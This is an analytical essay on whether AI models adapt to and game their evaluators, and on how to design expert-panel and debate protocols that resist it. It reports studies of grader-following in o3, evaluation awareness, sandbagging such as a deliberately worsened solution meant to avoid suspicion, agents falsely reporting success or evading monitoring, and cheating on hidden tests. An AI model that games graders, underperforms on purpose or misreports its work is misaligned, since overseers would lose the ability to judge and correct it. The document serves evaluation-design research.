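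Since LLM judges tend to favour their own answers, a related judge might also prefer M's similar style. Lorenz and Fritz faced a mild form of this problem when they had GPT-5.5 label the kinds of reasoning in 1,862 written explanations. Compared with the human experts' explanations, it found each kind an average of 26 percentage points more often in GPT-5.1's and 9 points more often in Claude's. GPT-5.1's explanations were also about three times as long as the human ones, which could account for much of the difference. Lorenz and Fritz consider the bias towards a related model small but not zero for descriptive labels like these. It could be larger for quality ratings, which depend more on the judge's taste.

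A related judge may rate M's answers highly because they are better, or because it favours M. A developer can check by having people rate the same answers. Suppose the related judge rates M's answers eight points higher than people do, and an unrelated model's answers three points higher. The extra five points for M suggest that the judge favours the related model. The two models' answers should be similar in quality and length, because a general tendency to rate good or long answers higher than people do could produce the same gap.

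## Whether present systems adapt to whoever is judging them

A judge model from M's own family may favour M by accident. One of the three conditions for gaming, a channel to the evaluators, plainly exists, because developers already have models debug their own tests. The evidence is more mixed for the other two, which are that models' behaviour fits their evaluators' biases and that something pushes it that way. Most of this evidence comes from coding tasks and safety tests rather than panels of experts.

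### Whether models follow their grader

A model that acts to get reward from its grader usually behaves like one that does what its developer intended, because graders mostly reward the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of model by teaching models that the grader and someone else want different things. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

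They taught these beliefs by training models further on invented news articles, memos and academic papers. For example, one copy of a model read that the automated grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy read the reverse. Python programs work equally well with either. The documents described preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so neither copy could simply imitate what it had read. The measure is

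$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate when the grader prefers double}-\text{rate when leadership prefers double}$$

where the rate is the share of programs that use mainly double quotation marks.

The comparison needs both copies because results from one would be ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks might use them more because it infers that users like them too, or because it has read so much about them. If the reading raises their use from 50% to 70% in both copies, the gap between the copies is zero. If the copy taught that the grader likes them uses them 90% of the time and the other copy 30%, the gap is 60 points, and the model is following the grader's preference.

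The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that they trained 36 copies of each version, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late versions. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. The increase was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some other tasks.

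Choosing quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. This time the documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
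|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed its behavior little, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise in most cases. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators to avoid trouble, showed a similar pattern. An evaluator who tested only the copy that expected a reward for honesty would have judged the model far too favorably.

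To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party for all three. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

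The upward trend comes from a single training run of an older model, without the safety training that released models receive. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the trend with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. The replication was a course project, and negative results with this method are hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that finding nothing in a new model could mean only that the setup was poor. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

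### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It aims to identify which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause.

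A toy model in *Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, shows why more varied training might favour reward-seeking. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about the reward or does not. If the model reasons this way with probability $p$, and earns an average reward of $r$ when it does and $l$ when it does not, then

$$\text{expected reward}=p\,r+(1-p)\,l$$

Training increases $p$ as long as $r$ is larger than $l$. The push on the log-odds is $p(1-p)(r-l)$. If reasoning about the reward earns an extra 0.2, the push is about 0.002 when $p$ is 1% and 0.05 when $p$ is 50%, so a rare habit spreads slowly at first. Meanwhile, the model gets better at the task by ordinary means, which raises $l$ and may remove the advantage before the habit becomes common.

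The variety of training tasks can change whether a model mainly learns task-specific skills or learns to reason about the reward. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training steps. If they all go to one task, the model gets 1,000 steps of practice in that task's skills. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, the model gets only 10 steps of practice in each task's skills. But it still gets 1,000 steps of practice in reasoning about the reward if what it learns about the reward on one task carries over fully to the others.

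The argument depends on reward-seeking having an initial advantage and carrying over at least as well as other skills. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the sharp division of attempts into two kinds. A reader commented that arithmetic probably carries over well too, without being reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore also favour skills that developers want, and developers can't use the model alone to predict how much of each they will get.

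### Whether models can tell who is judging

A model can tailor its work to a particular evaluator only if it has or can infer some information about that evaluator. Atla, a company that develops LLM judges, designed an experiment to test this during a research sprint organised by AISI. A model talks to a judge after receiving the judge's true identity, a false one or none, and then guesses the judge's identity. With three candidates, a model with no useful information would be right a third of the time. The researchers also compare the judge's scores. If the model scores higher with true information than with false information, it may be adapting to that judge's preferences. Atla published the design without results.

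A model might recognise its judge from the judge's replies without using that knowledge, or it might exploit the judge's name when told it, even if it could never have guessed it. Knowing the reader can also help a writer produce a better answer, so higher scores would not prove gaming. Having an unrelated judge score the same answers would help distinguish better answers from gaming. If only the named judge's scores rose, the model probably catered to that judge's tastes.

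There is much more evidence on the cruder ability to recognise a test. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an evaluation. On five safety benchmarks, the rate was about 1% during initial training on text. It rose substantially when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply when it learned from choices between answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. A later version with about three more weeks of reinforcement learning mentioned evaluations roughly twice as often. Bharadwaj and Kirk also cite a finding by AISI and the company Goodfire that such awareness makes models look safer than they are. Although reinforcement learning made Olmo more likely to mention evaluations, vigji found no sign that it made Olmo side with its grader.

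Models may also recognise tests without saying so. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal inside Llama 3.3 70B that distinguishes test prompts from real ones. Their best general-purpose detector scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It classified every prompt in one set of deception tests as test-like, 94% in another and 37% in a third, whose short descriptions were more realistic.

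Evidence that this signal controls behaviour was weak. The researchers instructed the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adjusting the signal restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adjusting other internal features restored at most 25%, and one of the more effective features concerned Japanese emoticons. Adding a line to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use restored 83%. The model's internal activity contained information about whether it was in a test, but the experiment did not show that the model used this information when it underperformed.

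A model's ability to recognise tests already affects how outside reviewers read safety results. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR's main disagreement was that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can spoil a test of reward-seeking. When Højmark and colleagues stated in the prompt that the grader's preference conflicted with the user's, one model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and followed the user's preference. These transcripts are hand-picked, but they show how a model could appear loyal to users because it was trying to please a grader. Teaching the model the grader's preference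 through documents is meant to avoid this problem, although more capable models might notice that too.

None of this is the same as knowing what would persuade a particular panel. M could be certain it was being evaluated and still not know whether the nine experts would respond more to a low number, a hesitant tone or a list of failures.

### Adaptation without intent

Training can fit a model's behaviour to its evaluators even if the model never identifies them. The standard example is a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, on models that are now old, in which human approval rose much more than correctness. A less well-known part of the study helps to explain this result. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, which they gave only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even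 fell. On the question-answering task, the model had learned to pick the right answer but not to explain it convincingly, so people often chose "unsure".

The first kind of training improved persuasiveness but barely improved accuracy, and the second did the reverse. If M's training rewarded only correct results, experts who judge M by its explanations could therefore underrate it. Their low estimates would help M pass, even though M had not gamed the panel.

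Later work found similar effects in other settings. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which models learned shortcuts such as expressing too much confidence in their answers or appearing safe only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases, ordinary performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common, so a developer tracking only performance would have missed the problem. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove. Because the environments were controlled, these results don't show how often training produces such habits in practice.

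*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real-world sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. Some said that reviewing agents had given approval when they hadn't. The study also found severe monitoring evasion in about 2% of sessions. A false report of success is closer to gaming a panel than most evidence from coding is, because it can change what a reader thinks of the work. The rate doesn't show whether agents adjusted their reports to suit the reader.

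### Cheating on tasks

Evidence that models cheat on tasks is easier to find. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's shortcuts included extracting information about a task's hidden tests.

A cheating rate does not measure a model's influence on a panel's judgment. When a model cheats, it typically raises its score without doing the intended work. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, describes models finding information about the solution that they would not have in the realistic setting. Experts who trust the inflated score will make wrong judgments, but staff can correct the score by finding and removing the affected runs. This would not fix a digest that presents accurate results in a misleading order,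 and a model with a cheating rate of zero could still write such a digest.

Cheating would also tend to hurt M in its safety assessment, where it needs a low estimate. Even when used only to measure shortcuts, cheating rates depend on the detector. NIST cautions that its counts reflect what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

The two kinds of behaviour may be connected, since the models that Redwood Research trained to cheat also sided with the grader more often. But that comparison involved only two models, and their gaps grew by very different amounts.

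### What would count as deliberate tailoring

None of these experiments let a model choose which numbers, order or comparisons to show its evaluators and then measured whether those choices changed the evaluators' judgment of it. An incident with Claude Mythos Preview comes closer. According to Anthropic's account, cited by Højmark and colleagues, the model submitted a deliberately worsened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But a single incident can't show how common such choices are, and no panel was estimating the model's abilities.

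A direct test would have to keep M's test results the same while changing whether it believes a low or a high estimate leads to release. Suppose M writes many digests, half under each belief. If it opens with the 2% figure in 60% of digests under both beliefs, it probably has a fixed habit. If the share is 60% when it believes a low estimate leads to release and 15% when it believes a high one does, M is choosing the figure for its consequences. A generally helpful, modest or confident style would not explain that difference.

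Researchers would have to vary who reads M's digest to show that M also fits it to the evaluator. M might lead with a number for readers who are prone to anchoring and with a comparison for readers who are not. If the panel's estimates did not move as well, M's attempt to game the protocol would have failed. Writing the same digest every time would count against deliberate tailoring but would not rule out gaming, because training can favour a fixed habit that happens to sway most evaluators.

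Asking M what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers about hypothetical situations are unlikely to represent what an agent built on it would do. A questionnaire gives a short description and a few options, while an agent has to find the relevant facts among messages and files and can act through many tools. The answers are also informative only if the model can predict its own behaviour and reports it accurately. The argument applies to reassuring and alarming answers alike, though they describe their evidence as preliminary.

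### The worried and the sceptical reading

One reason to worry about gaming is that most of what it requires already exists, and more reinforcement learning seems to strengthen some of it. Reinforcement learning increased grader-following in o3 and test recognition in Olmo 3, and developers are using more of it. There are related signs in later models. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

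Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the image of a Potemkin village to describe the work of models that keep getting better at making things look good. On this view, the lack of a direct demonstration that present systems adapt to their judges offers little reassurance, because few researchers have looked for one and a model that recognised the test might behave well.

A sceptic would answer that the pieces of evidence come from different models in different settings. The o3 versions sided with an automated grader of code after reading thousands of documents about the grader's preferences. A panel of experts who meet after training is a very different judge, and nothing shows that a model would treat it as a grader. Safety training might also weaken the tendency. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns about such motivations but calls it "far from certain" that they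 will arise, partly because some training techniques help well-intentioned models earn nearly as much reward. Ordinary training for a confident, agreeable style could also explain much of what looks like tailoring.

The sceptic has the stronger case on what present systems have been shown to do, but the effect of pleasing graders also depends on what is being decided. Training mostly rewards success, so a habit of pleasing graders should make M look more capable. That would help M on a leaderboard or in a survey about usefulness, but in the safety assessment it would push the nine experts towards blocking release. To lower their estimates, M would need a different tendency, such as seeking deployment. Redwood Research treats this as another motivation that training might favour, but the experiments on o3 and Olmo 3 did not test for it.

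## Designing and testing a protocol that resists gaming

Staff can protect the panel without knowing whether M would try to lower the nine experts' estimates. M can game the panel only through cues, and a cue is hard to exploit if M cannot supply, predict or select it. If someone else writes the file, M cannot supply an anchor in it. If staff draw the wording by lot after M has finished its work, M cannot predict which wording an expert will see. If staff pick samples of that work at random, M cannot select the ones that make it look weakest.

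This principle leaves two gaps. Staff can accidentally introduce cues that bias the result even if M could never exploit them. The experts also have to see some of M's work, so M always has one way to influence their judgments.

### Measures borrowed from survey research

Survey researchers developed most of the available defences to deal with ordinary bias. The table applies them to M's panel.

| Measure | What it blocks | What remains |
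|---|---|---|
| Experts seal an individual estimate before they see M's account of itself | Effects of that account on the first estimate | Cues in M's work samples; shifts in later rounds |
| Someone else writes the evidence file and leaves out incidental numbers | M's choice of figures and emphasis | The writer's own slant; scores that M lowered by sandbagging |
| Staff fix reference classes, baselines and wording in advance | Choices that suit M's results | Poor choices in good faith |
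| Staff assign several question forms at random | Tuning to one wording | Cues that work under every wording |
| Staff hide which system did the work | Effects of M's reputation | A recognisable style |
| Staff use neutral wording and accept any percentage | Hints about the expected answer; lost detail | Experts' knowledge of what depends on the answer |
| Staff send everyone the same follow-up questions | One-sided corrections | Pressure that everyone feels |

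Sealed estimates also let staff measure the influence of M's account. If the experts' average is 20% before they read it and 14% afterwards, readers know that M's release depended on what M wrote. The account may contain real information that justifies some of the change, so each expert should also write down which facts changed their mind.

Staff can ask each expert to consider why their first estimate might be wrong and then give a second. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which averaging two such estimates from one person improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 7 points from averaging two people's estimates. Asking for a second estimate helps when experts are scarce, but a cue that affects both of a person's estimates will also affect their average.

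Removing numbers takes judgment, because some are evidence. The 2% in M's digest is a real result, so the file should include it in a table of all results, not in the opening sentence. Experts may also overlook numbers they need. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that one expert had apparently ignored the baseline and given an estimate three times lower, although the question was about how much AI would add. Staff can check for such contradictions before the experts see one another's answers.

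When METR surveyed technical workers about AI's value, it asked each person several versions of the question. Many participants reported survey fatigue, and METR noted that people might anticipate the consistency checks and adjust their answers. Giving each person one version at random avoids both problems. For M, half the respondents could estimate the probability that it can replace a researcher, and the other half the probability that it can't. If the first half answer 12% on average and the second half 78%, the implied probabilities that M can replace a researcher are 12% and 22%. The ten-point gap suggests that the wording matters, and the average of 17% depends less on either wording than the separate estimates do.

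Hiding M's identity is safer than asking evaluators to ignore it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), researchers told two LLM judges that each text was written by a human, a language model or an unknown author. They measured a label's effect by swapping the labels on a pair of texts and comparing how often the judge chose the first text. Both judges preferred texts labelled as human to those labelled as machine-written, and preferred either to texts of unknown origin. They almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations, so the explanations would not have revealed the bias. Human experts who use M every day may recognise its style even without a label. Staff can check for this by asking them afterwards to guess which system wrote each text and seeing whether they do better than chance.

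### What these measures cost

Withholding M's explanations can remove useful information along with the cues. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) re-examines an experiment in which people predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants that an AI adviser was 85% accurate, although it was really about 60% accurate. The researchers then tried several ways to reduce reliance on the adviser, such as giving people more time. Whatever made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow correct advice. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the adviser was about as accurate as people working alone.

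Collins argues that this was not really an anchoring bias, since people had good reason to trust an adviser that the researchers had recommended. Collins also cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. People may therefore rely on AI too little in many ordinary tasks. That is a reason to show the experts M's account eventually, but not first, because M may have an interest in the outcome here, and a good record on ordinary tasks does not establish that it describes itself accurately.

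The measures also require more people and time. Experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one of Murray and colleagues' risk models, and using several question forms splits an already small panel into smaller groups.

If staff never publish the question forms, the protocol is harder to check because outsiders cannot tell whether the wording was fair. Staff can deposit the forms with an independent organisation beforehand and publish them after the decision. When developers must withhold evidence, reviewers can at least disclose that it was withheld. In its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, developers can use whatever is published to prepare for later evaluations.

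### Hidden tests and a developer who adapts

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. An evaluator wants a model to do well on every task that matters to society, weighted by how often each task arises, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants a high score on the evaluator's test and may know about tasks the evaluator does not.

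If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer does best by training for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best result for society when important tasks lie outside it. Even a test with no leaked questions has this weakness, because the developer can specialise in the kinds of task it contains.

Now suppose that the evaluator draws one task at random from its private collection after the developer has submitted the model. The developer has to train for everything it thinks might come up. If it overestimates how much the evaluator knows, it will even train for tasks that the evaluator has never thought of. Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

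$$4B\times\text{TV}$$

$B$ is the most that the choice of model could change the score on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's expectations are from the tasks' real importance, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If coding and biology matter equally but the developer expects 60% coding, TV is 0.1 and the loss is at most $0.4B$. The loss can never exceed $B$, so the formula is informative only when TV is below 0.25.

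Repeated use weakens the protection. Suppose the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter, then learns from each round which ones the evaluator tends to use. If it has seen $m$ tasks in total, out of $F$ that exist, the limit on the loss becomes

$$4B\,\frac{m}{m+F}$$

With 400 tasks and ten revealed per round, the limit is 36% of $B$ after four rounds and 98% after 13. The formula gives no guarantee beyond 13 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks per round leaks information more slowly but makes the score noisier. If scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of even ten tasks has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, which is too large to distinguish systems with similar scores.

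The evaluator can recover by changing what it tests. In the theory, it finds gaps, for example from users' complaints about failures the tests did not predict, and shifts part of the test towards them each round. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks requiring eight skills, based on real models' answers to a large set of exam questions. The evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that required none of four hidden skills. Without corrections, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. When the evaluator corrected 10% or 20% of its test each round, the loss rose at first and then fell.

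In practice, evaluators may struggle to keep up. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM, a collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. A secret list that never changes is therefore only a temporary defence. The same probably applies to a panel's question forms. If staff have 12 forms and publish three after each assessment, M's developer could know them all after four assessments.

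The theory assumes that the developer wants a high score, so it fits a leaderboard better than M's safety assessment. If a low estimate allows release, hidden random tasks give the developer a reason to make M look weak at everything that might come up. This is harder than making it look weak on a published list, and the developer would lose customers if M really were weak. But a model that could recognise tests might underperform only on them, so hidden tasks for a safety assessment also need to resemble ordinary work.

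### An adversarial test of the protocol

Before relying on a panel, staff can test how easily a cue shifts its evaluators' estimates. They randomly assign each evaluator either a neutral evidence file or one with a candidate cue. Both files must contain the same facts. For example, both could include M's 2% on long tasks, but one could open with it and the other list it in a table. If only one file contained the figure, the two groups' estimates might differ because one group had reasonably learned from it.

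Each person should answer without discussing the file, since people in the same discussion influence one another. Eight groups of eight provide much less independent evidence than 64 people working alone.

A test with more than two versions can show what causes a difference. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a design for LLM judges that compare two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older method. The summaries stay the same and their order is random, but the labels vary. A judge sees no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, impressive but uninformative badges, or swapped labels followed by a correction. The badges show whether even an uninformative label would change the verdict, and the correction shows whether the truth undoes the effect of a false label. Staff could test M's panel similarly by correcting a misleading figure after the experts have read it.

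When groups differ, staff can find out which is closer to the truth by using files about earlier models whose abilities they now know. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports a similar test of LLM judges that could investigate an AI agent's work for themselves. Automatic checks established whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers then told the judges that an expert had already found the work complete or incomplete, which changed some verdicts. More capable judges were no less susceptible, so a developer cannot assume that a stronger judge will resist such a cue.

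### How many people the test needs

The required number depends on the size of the effect, which researchers express as $d$, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. Each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{16}{d^2}$$

people. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. The table assumes that individual estimates of M's ability have a standard deviation of six percentage points.

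| Effect size $d$ | Shift in the estimate | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 points | 400 |
| 0.5 | 3 points | 64 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 points | 20 |
| 1.4 | 8.5 points | 8 |

A panel is too small for staff to test whether its judgments have shifted. With 16 people in two groups, they could reliably detect only effects of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. They would detect a three-point shift, which can decide whether M passes, only about one time in six. Finding no significant difference would therefore give them almost no reassurance that the judgments hadn't shifted.

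Staff can test fewer people by having each one judge two earlier models, one with the cue and one without, and varying which model gets the cue. If people's two answers have a correlation of $r$, the test needs about $16(1-r)/d^2$ people in total. For an effect size $d$ of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5, that is 32 people instead of 128. But someone who sees files with and without the cue may guess what the test is about.

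Even 32 specialists may be hard to find, so staff could screen many cues with simulated panels, then test the most influential ones on technically trained volunteers. Volunteers may react differently from the nine experts, so staff should treat the results as only a rough guide to how easily the cues might sway the experts.

### Why fixed cues are not enough

A protocol can pass tests against several fixed cues and still fail against a system that chooses its cue for each evaluator. Suppose three cues each sway a different third of the evaluators. Testing any one cue on all the evaluators would show it swaying only a third of them, but a system that gave each evaluator the cue that works on them could sway them all.

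*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of this for attacks on a language model. For each input $x$, it takes the most damaging attack $a$ available, then averages over inputs:

$$V_{\text{adaptive}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a\,\text{Impact}(x,a)\right]$$

The impact is 1 if the attack produces a bad decision and 0 otherwise. Choosing among the same attacks at random cannot do more damage on average than the formula gives. The formula is an upper limit because a real attacker may not know which attack works best on each input. If M can only give all nine experts the same text, it also cannot tailor its cues to each expert, although one text could contain several cues.

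*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that evaluations that ignore a system's ability to plan around them will probably become uninformative. It recommends using game theory to check the arguments that developers base on evaluations. For M's panel, this means asking what M would do if it knew the protocol and wanted a particular answer.

Staff can approximate an adaptive opponent by asking a red team (people who play the attacker) to lower estimates without changing any facts. The team can revise its file after seeing how practice evaluators respond. Staff should then test the final version on new people, because the best of many attempts may look effective by luck. If the team tried 20 files that had no effect, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant difference. Even a well-run exercise shows only what that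 team could achieve, and M might do better.

### Reporting a margin around the threshold

Staff can use the cue test to decide how far below 15% an estimate should be before they release M. Suppose 128 people take part and the cue lowers their estimates by an average of 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1.6-point rise to a 2.6-point fall. Staff should then allow for the possibility that the cue lowered the estimate by 2.6 points, even though the measured effect is small and not statistically significant.

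They also need to allow for random disagreement. The average of nine estimates has a standard error of two points, so a one-sided 95% margin is 3.3. If the panel's average is 11%, the cautious upper limit is

$$11\%+2.6\%+3.3\%=16.9\%$$

This is above the threshold, so staff should report that the result is too close to call. They could report it as clearly below the threshold only if the average were 9.1% or less. They should decide in advance whether a close result blocks release or leads to more testing.

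According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration was only just below the company's threshold, so its public statement that the figure was less than double needed a margin of error. If the range includes the threshold, the verdict should be "too close to call", whichever side the central estimate falls on.

### The nine-expert protocol, redesigned

In the original protocol, the experts read M's digest before they estimated anything. A redesigned version could work as follows.

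1. Before testing M, staff register the question, the threshold, the reference classes and their weights, the baselines, the rule for combining answers and the response to a close result. They define "replace" by listing a junior researcher's duties. They also add a question about how much M would speed up research, since it could do that without replacing anyone.
2. Someone who has not read M's digest compiles the evidence. The file contains every test result in a fixed table and 20 randomly chosen samples of M's work, without M's name. M does not help to run or debug the tests. Staff check for sandbagging separately, because experts cannot correct scores that M has deliberately lowered.
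3. Staff give 128 volunteers a file about an earlier model. Half receive the plain version and half a version that a red team has worded to lower estimates. The result sets the margin.
4. Staff assign each expert by lot to the "could" or "could not" wording. The experts answer in the four-step format, then seal their answers. Nine people are too few to measure the effect of the wording, but using both versions stops one of them from shifting everyone.
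5. All the experts read the same account by M and can send questions only as a group. Each records a second estimate and the facts that changed it.
6. The experts discuss their reasons in two separate groups. One member of each group argues against the prevailing view. Wintle and colleagues cite a review of five studies in which such a devil's advocate improved decisions by between 0.13 and 0.64 standard deviations. Everyone then gives a final anonymous estimate and answers the same follow-up questions.
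7. Staff publish the average and median from each stage, the results of both groups, the estimate from each reference class and the margin.

The margin makes M much less likely to pass by gaming, but it also blocks more of the acceptable models. The table gives the chance of release if the cue test gives the same result as in the example above. A "17%" model is one that well-informed experts would put at 17%.

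| Model | Original rule, nine experts | With margin, nine experts | With margin, 36 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17%, with a cue that lowers estimates by three points | 69% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 10%, with no cue | 99% | 33% | 78% |

A larger panel would pass more of the models that should pass, because it reduces the allowance for random disagreement. But if experts accepted invitations at the same rate as in the ransomware study, staff would have to invite about 170 to recruit 36. Staff could instead enlarge the cue test, which doesn't need specialists. If 800 volunteers showed the same half-point shift, the margin for hidden bias would fall to 1.3 points, and a panel of nine would release the 10% model about 58% of the time.

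## Debate and peer prediction as protocols for biased evaluators

The redesigned panel keeps cues away from the nine experts, but it also blocks many acceptable models. Debate and peer prediction leave the evaluators' biases in place and change the rewards so that a system should do worse if it exploits those biases.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The method assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Suppose M's digest opens with its 2% score on long research tasks. An opponent that wins if the experts rate M as capable has a reason to point out how well M did on shorter tasks.

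Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a model gains less from gaming its judge when it faces an opponent. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model to judge its solutions and supply the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, its approval kept rising while accuracy fell. In the debate version, the model also played a critic who argued against each solution. When the judge gave the solver a reward of $r$, the critic received $1-r$. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable throughout training. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

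However, the critic could also exploit the judge's bias towards longer criticisms. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left the critic less room to explain real flaws. Adding an opponent to M's panel would likewise give a second system an incentive to exploit the experts' biases.

### Letting the opponent overrule the evaluators

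A debate can also fail because the judge has a blind spot that one side can steer the argument into. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, sets out AISI's proposal for dealing with this. A proponent defends a claim, an opponent attacks it, and the argument comes down to small questions that people answer. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The opponent may therefore choose a set of questions $R$ and replace people's answers to them, as long as

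$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}(x\in R)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ describes how often each question $x$ comes up. If both sides have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, the proponent can win only with an argument that holds under every set of errors of that size. People's real mistakes are one such set, so those mistakes cannot make a false claim win.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so the opponent may overrule ten answers. An argument for releasing M that depends on a single answer will fail. If an argument needs only a majority of 21 answers to support it, and all 21 do, it will survive because at least 11 supporting answers will remain.

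The opponent can't write out a decision for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of the opponent before the debate and asking it, one question at a time, whether to overrule the answer. Organisers can then test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it stays within the limit. But the opponent would have to work out a great deal before the debate began.

### What a low error rate leaves out

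Evaluators who get only 1% of ordinary questions wrong can still get every question that decides a debate wrong. Suppose they answer 10,000 ordinary questions and get 100 wrong, all about whether hesitant writing shows a lack of ability. If the debaters steer the argument so that it depends on 20 of those 100 questions, the evaluators will get all 20 wrong.

The effect of the opponent's allowance then depends on how the organisers measure it. If it is 1% of the questions in the debate, the opponent cannot overrule any of the 20. If it is 1% of ordinary questions, the opponent can overrule all 20 and stop the false claim, but the same allowance would also stop a true claim whose evidence lay in an equally narrow area. The second measure may also be hard to apply, because organisers can observe which questions trained debaters raise but may not know how often each comes up in ordinary use.

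The computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone could set $\varepsilon$ by experiment when many questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. For example, if such a team disagreed with ordinary evaluators on 15 of 500 questions, 3% would be a reasonable first estimate of $\varepsilon$, though it would not include mistakes that both groups made.

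Irving also suggests raising $\varepsilon$ until the protocol starts to block useful work, then lowering it a little. This finds the strictest rule that developers can work with, which may not be strict enough. If the protocol blocks useful work when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5%, and evaluators are wrong 3% of the time, the guarantee does not apply.

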